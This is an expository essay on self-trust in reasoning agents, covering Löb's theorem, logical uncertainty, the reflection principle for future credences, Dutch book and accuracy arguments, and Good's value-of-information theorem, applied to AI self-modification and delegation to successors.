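# Trusting One's Own Future Beliefs: Self-Trust in Reasoning Agents and What It Implies for Self-Modification

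## What it means to trust a later self that has thought for longer

Self-trust, in the theory of rational agents, is an agent's reliance today on the beliefs it will hold later, after it has seen more evidence or done more computing. People often rely on themselves this way, as when someone puts off a decision until morning, assuming their judgement will be at least as good then as it is tonight. Philosophers study self-trust as a constraint on rational degrees of belief, and logicians encounter it when they ask what a formal theory can prove about its own reliability. In AI safety, it matters for self-modification, because a program that can rewrite its own code, or build another program to carry on its work, has to decide whether to rely on the result. The predecessor is the agent that decides now, and the successor is the later or rewritten agent that will act. The two may be the same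 agent at different times.

### An engine that costs energy

A forum post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, presents the problem as a decision about saving energy. An AI knows the full description of the fixed environment it lives in, so every question about its world is a mathematical one. It makes decisions by consulting a deduction engine, a component that proves mathematical statements. The AI could save energy by replacing the engine with a pseudo-random evaluator, which marks statements true or false more or less by coin flip. The problem is what the AI would have to believe about its engine to be justified in keeping it.

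The engine can't prove that it is reliable, at least not in the obvious way. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can prove outright.

A commenter objected that the AI needs no such certificate because it should treat the swap like any other choice and deduce the consequences. A random evaluator would make the AI's future decisions random, and random decisions almost never give the best result, so the AI would keep its engine. On this view, trust is hardly a belief, since it follows from using the engine to decide everything, including what to do about the engine. The poster disagreed and described a choice between box A, which yields a nickel, and box B, which is fatal. Calling the engine useful for this choice means asserting that if the engine ranks A above B, then A is better. The engine could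 not consistently output that assertion without immediately concluding that A is better, whatever the boxes contained. The commenter still wanted to know why the AI may simply deduce consequences when choosing between boxes but must vouch for its engine when choosing whether to keep it.

The commenter is right about cases where the AI can work out now what the engine would conclude about the boxes, since it then needs no general opinion of the engine. But in those cases it has already done the deduction and spent the energy. The problem arises when the AI must choose before it has the answer, because the forecast "my decisions will go well if I keep the engine" then relies on inferring what is true from what the engine will output.

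Another commenter offered a simpler defence of the engine. The engine cannot prove that it ever proves a falsehood, but it can prove that the random evaluator does, so the evaluator is at least as bad. This is correct but doesn't settle the matter. The engine takes resources to run, so it should be removed if it is merely no worse than guessing.

### Uncertainty that only thinking removes

The AI can have good reason to keep the engine without being certain that it will answer correctly. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it is the actual one. Suppose the AI earns 1 unit for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and loses c units by running the engine. The guesser is right half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/2. If the AI's credence that the engine will answer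 correctly is q, the engine's expected payoff is q − c. The engine is therefore worth keeping when q is greater than 1/2 + c. If c is 0.1, for example, a credence of 0.61 is enough.

But q is a credence about mathematics, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for such credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Somebody who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they haven't seen. This is empirical uncertainty, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, and they haven't worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which some researchers now prefer to call "computational uncertainty",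 and they can remove it by thinking more, without observing the outside world.

Standard probability theory can model uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. So a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and if φ is false, it must be equally sure that φ is false. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient, so it is never uncertain about a digit. It would also have no use for a deduction engine, because it would already be certain of every theorem the engine could prove.

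Real agents are not in that position. A sensible agent that cannot quickly compute distant digits assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7, and Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that learns to do this. Such an agent doesn't know what it will believe after more thought, so it makes sense to ask whether it should rely on that later belief.

### Beliefs, choices and goals

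A predecessor might trust its successor's beliefs, choices or goals. These are easy to confuse because a friend we trust is usually trustworthy in all three. But if a chess player reads every position perfectly and wants to lose, we can trust their beliefs about chess and still not want them as a partner.

Separating beliefs from choices can make the problem easier. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers agents that act only on what they can prove, and what happens when one hands work to another. If the second agent may act on its own, the first has to affirm in advance that every judgement the second might ever reach is correct. The first can instead consider the second's conclusions one at a time if the second may only think and report, which is much more tractable. The paper suggests that for a self-modifying machine, this could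 mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

Whether an agent will keep its goals is a separate question from whether it should trust its later beliefs. People often argue that an agent will want to keep its present goals because a successor with other goals would serve them badly. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind this argument. The agent must judge possible futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a modification would change its later behaviour, and its reward function must not itself favour modification. An agent could meet all three conditions and still expect its successor to be badly misinformed. Formal work on goals often sets aside the question of beliefs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), for instance, an agent can change its utility function or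 its policy (its rule for choosing actions), but the model assumes that its observations do not depend on how it has modified itself.

Two definitions of trust are in use, and they attach to different items on this list.

Under the belief-based definition, a predecessor trusts its successor about a claim A if, on learning only that the successor's credence in A is r, it would adopt r as its own. If P is the predecessor's credences and Q is the successor's, the condition is P(A | Q(A) = r) = r, where the vertical bar means "given that". The forum post about the deduction engine uses a definition of calibration that leads to the same condition. The AI believes itself well calibrated about A if its credence in "at time T, the AI will believe A with probability p, and A is true" is p times its credence in the same statement without "and A is true". Dividing by the credence in the shorter statement,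 when that isn't zero, gives the formula above with p in place of r. One commenter thought this incomplete because errors can be correlated. For example, a reasoner who overrates one piece of evidence for a god will probably overrate the next piece too. The proposed fix was to ask the AI about combinations as well, such as its credence that it will believe both A and B when neither is true.

The decision-based definition comes from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other, it does not prefer to. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. In the deduction-engine question, that set contains only one modification, replacing the engine with the guesser.

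Either sort of trust can exist without the other. Suppose the engine is overconfident and reports credences of 99% for answers that are right 70% of the time. A predecessor that knows this will not adopt the 99%. It will still keep the engine, even if doing so lowers its expected score by 0.1, because 0.7 − 0.1 is more than the 0.5 it expects without the engine. If a corrected version becomes available and the AI faces bets whose size should depend on its confidence, it will want to switch, even though the original engine has not changed.

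In the opposite case, an agent wants to deter others from breaking a contract by threatening to retaliate in a way that would also harm itself. Demski and colleagues point out that the two most popular theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, both advise against carrying out the threat once someone has broken the contract, because by then the agent has nothing to gain from retaliating. The later self has the same goals as the earlier one but also knows that the contract has been broken. The earlier self would accept all of the later self's credences and would still change what it is going to do, if it could. So proving that an agent should adopt its successor's beliefs does not prove that the agent will leave its successor unmodified.

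### Approving a player without knowing its moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is now named after Vinge. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The entry uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. By building a program that played better than they could, its programmers deliberately gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

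The principle concerns what an agent can know with the computing power it has. Even someone with Deep Blue's code and the current position doesn't know its next move without computing it, just as they don't know a distant digit of pi. A reader of the entry objected that the programmers could have run the program by hand on paper and got every move right. This is possible in principle, but the reader also conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time.

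The programmers still had good grounds for running Deep Blue, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and that it selected moves for their prospects of winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show what this knowledge adds. An opponent assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's next move in each position, such as 5% each if there are 20 legal moves and the opponent has no idea which it will choose. A second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The opponent's forecasts of each move are identical for the two programs, but the forecasts of how the game will go are very different. When Deep Blue makes a move the opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found something good that the opponent missed. When RandomBlue makes the same move, the opponent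 should expect to win sooner.

Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ in the same way as the engine and the guesser. Forecasts of their next outputs agree, so the reason to rely on Deep Blue and not on RandomBlue has to be a general fact about how each player picks its outputs. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term for reasoning about a cognitive system, particularly one much like oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will output.

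Deciding to think for longer has the same structure as designing a successor. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute can't know what it will conclude, or it wouldn't need the minute. It keeps thinking because it expects to still be trying to win, and if it expected to start trying to lose, it would move at once. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the individual steps to a later self. They argue that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals the same over time. In practice the two still differ in degree, because someone who builds a new agent from scratch has to instill goals in it, whereas a player who thinks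 for another minute mostly has them already.

None of this shows up in textbook decision theory, because it assumes logical omniscience. If an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, then once it knows that its later self will choose rationally, it also knows which actions that self will choose, so it never has to trust a self it cannot predict. When the later self has new evidence, the gap between trusting it and predicting it is modest, because the earlier self can often list the possible observations and work out what it ought to believe after each. It cannot do the same for a minute of further thought, because working out where the thinking leads would require doing the thinking. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of a research project on these questions, says that trusting someone is easy if you can anticipate everything they will do, but that this is not a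 realistic condition.

### Two principles called "reflection"

The phrase "reflection principle" names two different things, and neither is the Vingean reflection just described.

Philosophers who write about rational belief, including Dorst (2016) in *Evidence*, use "Reflection" for a family of rules about credences. The one that matters most for self-trust, credence reflection, requires that, given that your later credence in a claim will be r, your credence in it now should be r. This makes the belief-based definition of trust a requirement of rationality.

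Logicians use "self-trust" for a property of a formal theory. Soundness reflection for a theory T is the principle that whatever T proves is true: for every sentence A, if T proves A, then A. The principle doesn't involve probabilities or time. A self-modifying machine that works by proof could use something like it before rewriting itself, as assurance that any theorem it proves afterwards will be true.

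When r is 1, credence reflection makes an agent certain that if it will later be certain of A, then A is true. This looks very much like soundness reflection with "is certain of" in place of "proves". *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* raises the worry that Löb's theorem would then apply to credences too and make the agent certain of everything. It tentatively proposes a weaker condition, under which the AI's credence that it will believe A with probability p and be right need only lie between (p − 0.01) and (p + 0.01) times its credence that it will believe A with probability p. The post leaves open whether an agent can hold even this weaker belief without contradiction, and whether the belief would be strong enough to make the AI keep paying for its engine.

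## The reflection principle for future credences

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rationality requires credence reflection, where P again gives the agent's present credences and Q its later ones:

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r

for every claim A and every later credence r that the agent thinks possible.

Van Fraassen was motivated partly by his view of what it means to report a credence. As Green and Hitchcock explain in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), he takes "I am 70% sure" to express a commitment rather than describe the speaker's state of mind. On this view, someone who disowns her future credences is a little like someone who makes promises while announcing that her later promises won't count.

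People often replace the principle with a weaker consequence, that today's credence P(A) should equal the expectation of the later credence Q(A). Spohn (2023) derives this in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*. By the law of total probability, P(A) is the sum, over all values of r, of P(A | Q(A) = r) × P(Q(A) = r). Credence reflection lets us replace the first factor with r, which turns the sum into the expectation of Q(A).

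For a single claim, an agent's current credence can equal its expected later credence without satisfying the reflection principle. Suppose an agent with credence 0.3 in A is about to take a pill that will make it certain of A with probability 0.3 and certain of not-A with probability 0.7, regardless of whether A is true. Its expected later credence is 0.3, but the agent would be foolish to become certain of A now just because it learned that the pill will make it certain of A. A still looser version of the principle, which van Fraassen (1995) adopted when he generalized it, requires only that today's credence lie within the range of possible later ones.

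### An agent that expects to learn

The principle is most convincing when the later self differs only in having more evidence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in A, the claim that a patient has a certain infection. The agent is about to see a test result, which will be positive with probability 0.8 if the patient is infected and 0.2 if not. The probability of a positive result is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

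When an agent conditions on evidence, its new credence is the credence it already had given that evidence. The new credence is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, if the result is positive, and 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10, if it is negative. Weighting each new credence by the probability of the corresponding result gives 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3, the agent's original credence.

The full principle holds here too. Only a positive result leads to a credence of 0.63, so an agent that learns it will have that credence can infer that the result will be positive. Its credence in A given a positive result is 0.63. With a more complicated test, several results might lead to the same later credence r. Learning that Q(A) = r then means learning that the test will give one of those results. The agent's credence in A is r given each of them, so it is also r given that one of them occurs.

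Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proves the general version and lists what the proof needs:

- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditioning, and can reasonably be certain that this is the right way to update.
- The agent is certain that whatever it learns will be true, so it will never mistake a negative result for a positive one.
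- The agent knows its own present credences, including its credence in A given each possible result. Otherwise it could not work back from "my credence will be 0.63" to "the result will be positive".

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, adds that the agent must already be able to express everything it might learn.

These assumptions matter even in simple cases. Suppose the laboratory calls only when the result is positive, and the agent doesn't treat the absence of a call as evidence. Its credence rises to 0.63 after a call and otherwise stays at 0.3. The agent never learns anything false, and it conditions on what it learns, but its two possible pieces of evidence are "the result is positive" and nothing at all, which do not form a partition. Its expected later credence is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.3, or about 0.43. The agent can therefore predict that it will, on average, become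 more confident that the patient is infected, even though it has no reason to be more confident now.

### The Dutch book argument

Van Fraassen's original argument did not assume that the agent will condition. It was a Dutch book argument, which tries to show that an agent is irrational by constructing a set of bets that the agent considers fair and that together guarantee it a loss. Briggs gives the general form of such arguments, which for credence reflection comes to this:

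1. An agent with credence p in a claim regards p dollars as a fair price, whether it is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If an agent violates credence reflection, there is a set of bets, each of them fair by the agent's credences when it makes the bet, that together guarantee a loss.
3. An agent whose credences make such a set of bets acceptable is incoherent.
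4. So an agent that violates credence reflection is incoherent.

The second premise is arithmetic. Suppose an agent thinks it is 50% likely to have credence 0.9 in A tomorrow, but its credence in A given that this happens is only 0.7. Today the agent sells a bookie a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and they agree to cancel the sale unless the agent's credence tomorrow is 0.9. The agent also bets 10 cents at even odds that tomorrow's credence will be 0.9. If it is, the bookie sells the agent an identical ticket for 90 cents.

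If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the payoffs of the two tickets cancel out. The agent has lost 20 cents on them and won 10 on the side bet, so it is 10 cents poorer. If tomorrow's credence is anything else, there is no ticket sale and the agent loses 10 cents on the side bet. In general, the guaranteed loss is the probability of the later credence multiplied by the gap between r and P(A | Q(A) = r), so any gap guarantees a loss as long as the agent gives that later credence a positive probability. The bookie must know in advance what odds the agent will offer tomorrow. Huttegger notes that there is no Dutch book if the agent announces its odds only as it goes along.

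In 1991 David Christensen objected to the third premise. A bookie can make the same sure profit from a married couple who share a bank account and disagree about A, by buying a ticket from the doubtful one and selling it to the confident one. The couple lose money, but we don't conclude that either of them is irrational. Christensen thinks one person at two times is in the same position. It is inconsistent to believe A and not-A at the same time, but there is nothing wrong with believing A on Monday and not-A on Tuesday.

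Briggs thinks this goes too far. Drawing inferences and making plans both require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do, and a policy of changing one's mind in ways that make no sense by one's present standards is a fault. But Briggs also rejects the argument for credence reflection, because some Dutch books reveal incoherence while others reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one is or will be incoherent. Briggs distinguishes the two by fixing the set of bets the agent has actually made and asking whether it would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have had different credences. If the agent's credence tomorrow turns out not to be 0.9, it has made only the first two bets. Those two are not bound to lose, because they would have earned the agent 80 cents if its credence had been 0.9 and A had been false. The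 loss is guaranteed only because, in that world, the agent would also have bought the second ticket. When credences break the laws of probability, by contrast, one fixed set of bets loses in every possible world.

I find Briggs's diagnosis more useful than Christensen's because it explains why an agent can violate credence reflection without making a mistake. An agent that expects to become overconfident tomorrow is predicting a fault in its later credences, and it may well be right.

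### Expecting to be drunk

Bob is going out tonight and expects to drink a lot. He also expects that by midnight he will be completely confident that he is fit to drive. Under credence reflection, he should already be just as confident that he'll be fit to drive at midnight, which is absurd.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) takes this case from Christensen and points out that deferring to an advisor means deferring both to the advisor's information and to their judgement, which is the way they form opinions from that information. At midnight Bob may well have more information than he has now, but his judgement will be impaired, so he should defer to his midnight self only partially. Elga thinks that full deference is rare even with sober advisors. For example, we follow a trusted weather forecaster when she is confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants,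 we would conclude that she had gone mad.

Elga splits the problem of how much weight to give a partly trusted advisor into two questions. The first is how good the advisor's judgement is, which he doesn't try to answer in general, and the second is what to do once we have assessed it. He recommends giving equal weight to an advisor whose judgement we consider as good as our own. If two equally good judges of horse races disagree about which horse won, each should think the other is as likely to be right as they are. He extends the approach to advisors who are better or worse judges than we are, which covers Bob's midnight self, a much worse judge of Bob's driving than Bob is now.

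Briggs offers a formula that covers cases like this:

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what conditioning on true evidence would have justified. In one example, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If you end up certain of heads, there is a 90% chance that he knew and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. Your current credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, which makes D 0.05. In another example, from Christensen, a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. D is then nearly 0.99, and learning that you will have taken the drug doesn't change your opinion about whether you can fly.

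Briggs acknowledges that the formula follows trivially from the laws of probability, since D equals r minus the left-hand side. An agent can't use it to learn anything that the agent's credences did not already settle. But like Bayes' theorem, the formula breaks a hard question into parts that may be easier to estimate.

### Expecting to forget

Joe had sushi for breakfast and remembers it vividly. A year from now he'll have forgotten and will think it unlikely that he had sushi on this particular morning, but he shouldn't doubt it now.

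Some philosophers responded to such cases by restricting credence reflection to agents that don't expect to lose information. Elga thinks that this gives up too much, because a later opinion can still be a good guide even when the later self lacks something we know. Suppose you have secretly seeded the clouds and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, but you shouldn't ignore her either. You should believe what she would believe if you told her about the clouds. Applied to one's later self, the rule is

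P(A | my later credences are Q) = Q(A | X)

where X is whatever the agent knows now and will have lost by then. Joe's later self doubts that he had sushi, but is confident of it given the memories Joe has this morning, so Joe should be confident now.

The reflection principle needs a further repair for cases where you lose track of time. Suppose you are waiting for a train that has a 50% chance of arriving, and if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. You have no watch. After 55 minutes you'll suspect that the hour may have passed, and your credence that the train will ever arrive will have dropped to, say, 40%. You can predict this drop now, but it gives you no reason to lower your current credence. Elga's solution is to match your current credence to the one you will have after 55 minutes, conditional on exactly 55 minutes having passed.

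Briggs reaches the same verdict about forgetting with a different argument. Conditioning never makes an agent less sure of something it was certain of, so an agent that expects to forget does not expect to condition, and the qualified principle doesn't apply to it. The same argument also covers a case from Frank Arntzenius in which nobody forgets anything. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You are now on the mountain road. When you arrive, your memories will be accurate, but you won't be able to tell that they are, so your credence that you came by the mountains will fall to 1/2. Elga's rule also gives the right answer here, since "I am on the mountain road" is part of X.

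Of the two repairs, Elga's is more useful because the agent can still get advice from the forgetful self. But it depends on that self's conditional credences being sound. If Joe will also forget how reliable his memories are, what his later self would believe given those memories may be a poor guide.

### Not knowing what one believes now

The last assumption on Briggs's list can fail because people are often unsure how confident they are. In the patient example, suppose the agent's actual credence in the infection is 0.3, but it can't introspect precisely. As far as it can tell, its credence might equally well be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Conditioning on a positive test would raise these to 0.5, 0.63 and 0.73.

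Now suppose the agent learns that its credence after the test will be 0.5. It can infer that the result will be positive and that its present credence is 0.2. If it thinks that its present credence has nothing to do with the patient, it should respond only to the positive result and move to 0.63. So P(A | Q(A) = 0.5) is 0.63, and credence reflection fails, even though the agent is certain that it will condition on true evidence.

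One response is that the case is impossible. Spohn is inclined to think that someone who doesn't know her exact credences doesn't have exact credences, just as someone who isn't aware of any pain isn't in pain. Christensen doubts that we know our credences so precisely. Either way, it would be odd if an agent needed perfect introspection before it could reasonably rely on what it will think tomorrow. The intuitive case for credence reflection is that a later self who reasons well and has more information is worth listening to, and that doesn't require perfect introspection.

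Bronfman makes this point about the formal derivations and proposes replacing the assumption of perfect access with a formally weaker assumption of self-trust. The patient example shows how this could help. Suppose the agent doesn't know its present credence in advance, but treats it, whatever it turns out to be, as a sensible response to its evidence. It would then adopt 0.2 on learning that this credence is 0.2, and adding the positive result would bring it to 0.5, as credence reflection requires.

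Spohn shows that deferring to one's present credences about everything, including claims about those credences, amounts to being certain what they are. So assuming that an agent defers to its present credences is weaker than assuming that it is certain what they are only if the deference is restricted to claims about the outside world. An agent that isn't certain that its own credences are the ones to defer to is a modest expert, and deference to modest experts needs a different principle.

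### Reflection as a test for learning

Huttegger defends the principle despite these exceptions, arguing that its critics misunderstand what a Dutch book is for. They assume that an agent facing one must change its present credences to match its later ones, and then find cases where this would be crazy. But a Dutch book only shows that there is an inconsistency, and the agent still has to work out what to do about it. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to distort his beliefs, so his credences violate reflection. Huttegger says the violation correctly indicates that Ulysses expects to update irrationally, but implies nothing about what he should believe before the song starts.

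Huttegger, like the philosopher Brian Skyrms, holds that credence reflection distinguishes genuine learning from other ways of changing one's mind. An agent that violates it can't also think it will form its later credences in an epistemically rational way. Huttegger therefore has to call forgetting a kind of epistemic irrationality, although he adds that tolerating some forgetting can be reasonable, all things considered. Spohn calls ordinary forgetting "arational", which seems the better word, since someone who forgets a breakfast hasn't reasoned badly.

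Huttegger also has an argument that doesn't involve betting. One way to score a credence in A is by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if A is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. The earlier agent has credence 0.7 in A, given that it will later have credence 0.9. In the cases where it reaches 0.9, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25. If it planned to adopt 0.7 in exactly those cases, its expected score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. It needs no extra information to do this, since it is only relabelling its own later credences. An agent can expect to improve its later credences by relabelling them unless they satisfy reflection. Huttegger proves this for a wide class of scoring rules, those on which an agent always expects its present credence to be more accurate than any other fixed number.

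This result is more general than the derivation from conditioning, because it doesn't require a list of possible evidence. Huttegger applies it to what Skyrms calls black-box learning, in which the agent can't describe in advance what will happen and knows only that it will end up with some new credence. One of his examples is an agent that is going to think about a topic for a while. But he works within standard probability theory, so the result does not cover logical uncertainty, which needs a separate theory like the one logical inductors provide.

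The accuracy argument also applies most directly to plans. An agent that can choose how it will respond to new information should choose a response that satisfies credence reflection. Bob is predicting that he will be overconfident at midnight, not choosing to be, and there is nothing wrong with his prediction.

Spohn accepts that credence reflection holds only for what he calls favourable changes, such as learning, and asks what should govern the unfavourable ones. His answer is to run the principle backwards. If I have forgotten when my dentist's appointment is and then find out what I believed about it yesterday, I should go back to yesterday's belief:

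Q(A | P(A) = r) = r

Spohn combines both directions into one rule: given your credences at the other time, adopt those of whichever self you take to be in the better epistemic position. The rule covers every change only if each one counts as either an improvement or a deterioration. Spohn defends this by arguing that credences are judged by a single standard, truth, and that a change we considered neither better nor worse would look arbitrary. He treats mixed changes as two steps. If I learn that I have a meeting with the president on Friday and at the same moment forget that I'd promised that hour to the vice president, I have improved once and deteriorated once. He admits he has no general solution for such sequences. An agent that first forgets something and then learns something else can neither trust its final state nor dismiss it, so it has to ask what it would have believed if it had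 learned without forgetting.

### Is the principle empty?

Credence reflection now seems to mean that you should trust your later self whenever it deserves trust. If "learning" just means a change that satisfies reflection, then learning trivially satisfies reflection.

The charge is fair against some versions of the defence, but not against Briggs's. The conditions in the qualified principle do not mention reflection, so it is a real theorem that agents who meet them obey reflection. The theorem adds no new requirement, though, because an agent that has coherent credences and meets the conditions will satisfy reflection automatically.

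The theorem has consequences that people resist. Suppose a scientist at a small university believes she has made a major discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence today, rather than wait for the contrary evidence to arrive, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly.

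An agent can also use the principle to check a policy without first deciding whether the policy counts as learning. The agent waiting for a call from the laboratory could have calculated that its expected credence would rise from 0.3 to 0.43, which would have been enough to show that something was wrong with how it planned to update. Anyone who plans to count favourable results as support and explain away unfavourable ones will fail the same check.

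Credence reflection can't tell an agent which of its possible later selves to trust. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctoral programme where all the professors think that we may choose what to believe. She expects that if she enrols, she will become 90% confident that God exists. She should defer to that future self if she thinks the programme would make her sensitive to a kind of evidence she has been missing, but not if she thinks it would corrupt her standards. Spohn leaves this judgement to the agent, so someone who regards a drug-induced epiphany as an improvement and defers to it in advance satisfies his principle. We could still criticize her for thinking that the drug improves her judgement, but we would need some other evidence about what the drug does. A predecessor deciding whether to rely on its successor likewise needs independent grounds for thinking that the change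 will be an improvement.

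## Why more evidence and more thinking are worth having

An agent that trusts its later beliefs still has to decide whether to wait for them. Another test or another hour of thought delays the decision and may not change it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that when evidence is free, an agent that responds to it sensibly never expects to do worse by looking first. Ramsey had already given a similar argument in a note from the 1920s, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a paper from 1931.

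### Good's theorem

The patient has a 0.3 probability of infection, and the test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the patient is infected and 0.2 if not. Suppose treatment gains 1 unit if the patient is infected and loses 1 unit otherwise, while doing nothing yields 0. The table splits the expected payoff of each act by test result. For example, the patient is infected and tests positive with probability 0.24, and is healthy and tests positive with probability 0.14, so positive results contribute 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10 to the expected payoff of treating.

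| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that decides now has to pick a whole row, and the best row total is 0. An agent that waits for the test result can pick the better entry in each column, for a total of 0.10 + 0 = 0.10. The test is therefore worth 0.10 to the agent.

The general proof works the same way. Let the possible states of the world be K₁, K₂ and so on, the possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and the available acts A₁, A₂ and so on. The table entry for act Aⱼ and result eₖ is

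g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ and eₖ) × U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ)

where U is the utility of doing Aⱼ in state Kᵢ. Deciding now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j), the largest row total. Deciding after the result is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j), the sum of the largest entries in each column. Whichever act has the largest row total, its entry in each column is no bigger than the largest entry in that column. Adding up the columns shows that waiting is worth at least as much as deciding now. The two are equal only if a single act is at least as good as the others whatever the result.

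Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out most of what the proof takes for granted:

- The outcome depends only on the act and the state of the world, and the agent ranks acts by their average utility, weighting each state by its credence in that state.
- Looking costs nothing and changes neither the state nor the available acts. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
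- As in Briggs's proof, exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent is certain that it will learn which and condition on it. A prisoner would not be certain of this if he expected a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment showed.
- The agent is certain that it will then choose the best act by its new credences. A compulsive loser could update perfectly and still pick the worst one.

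The theorem also requires the agent to have exact credences and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise ones, such as a credence "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6", under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

The two assumptions about updating and choosing well make this a theorem about self-trust. The predecessor decides whether to look at the evidence, so it has to expect the successor to reason well. It isn't enough that the successor will in fact do so.

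### When the experiment is a calculation

Someone offers an agent a bet on a distant digit of pi. The agent wins 1 unit if the digit is even and loses 1.5 if it is odd. The agent has a credence of 0.5 that the digit is even, so the bet's expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The agent therefore declines and gets 0. It would need a credence above 0.6 to accept.

Now suppose the agent could first spend an hour on a fallible calculation that is equally likely to raise its credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. It would accept the bet at 0.9, expecting to gain 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, and decline at 0.1. The calculation is therefore worth half of 0.75, or 0.375, before accounting for the time and effort it takes.

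Good's theorem doesn't directly give this answer, because a standard Bayesian agent is logically omniscient. It already knows the digit, so it gains nothing by computing it.

Good allowed for credences that change through thinking alone, which he called dynamic probabilities. The philosopher Ian Hacking, also in 1967, proposed a weaker standard of coherence, which requires an agent's credences to respect the possibilities the agent has not yet ruled out, instead of the possibilities that logic allows. For someone who hasn't done the calculation, an even digit and an odd digit are both possible by this standard, although one of them is contradictory. A bookie who had worked out the digit could win money from this agent for certain, but so could a bookie who had peeked at a coin before taking bets on it. The agent isn't irrational in either case. On Hacking's approach, "the calculation comes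 out even" and "the calculation comes out odd" can serve as test results, and Good's proof still holds.

This still requires the agent to list in advance what it might discover by thinking. That is easy for a digit but hopeless for an open-ended problem, where the useful result may be an idea the agent hasn't had yet. Skyrms shows that the agent can do without the list if it satisfies credence reflection for its final credences.

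His argument uses a curve, V(p), for the expected payoff of the best available choice at credence p. In the digit example, V(p) is 0 up to p = 0.6 and 2.5p − 1.5 after that. Each act's expected payoff is a straight line, and V is the highest line at each p, so the curve can bend upwards but never downwards. On such a curve, the average height at several points is at least the height at the average point. Credence reflection implies that the average of the agent's possible later credences is its present credence, so the agent expects to do at least as well after thinking as before. In the example, V(0.9) and V(0.1) average 0.375, while V(0.5) is 0.

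The right average alone isn't enough, as the example of the pill that creates certainty at random showed. If the hour of thought brings the agent to 0.9 or 0.1 regardless of the digit, then half the time it will reach 0.9 and accept a bet that is really worth −0.25, so the hour is worth −0.125. If the digit is even in 70% of the cases where the agent reaches 0.9, the hour is worth 0.125, and at 60% it is worth nothing. In all of these cases, the successor expects to gain 0.75 from the bet, so the predecessor can't work out what the thinking is worth from how confident it will be afterwards.

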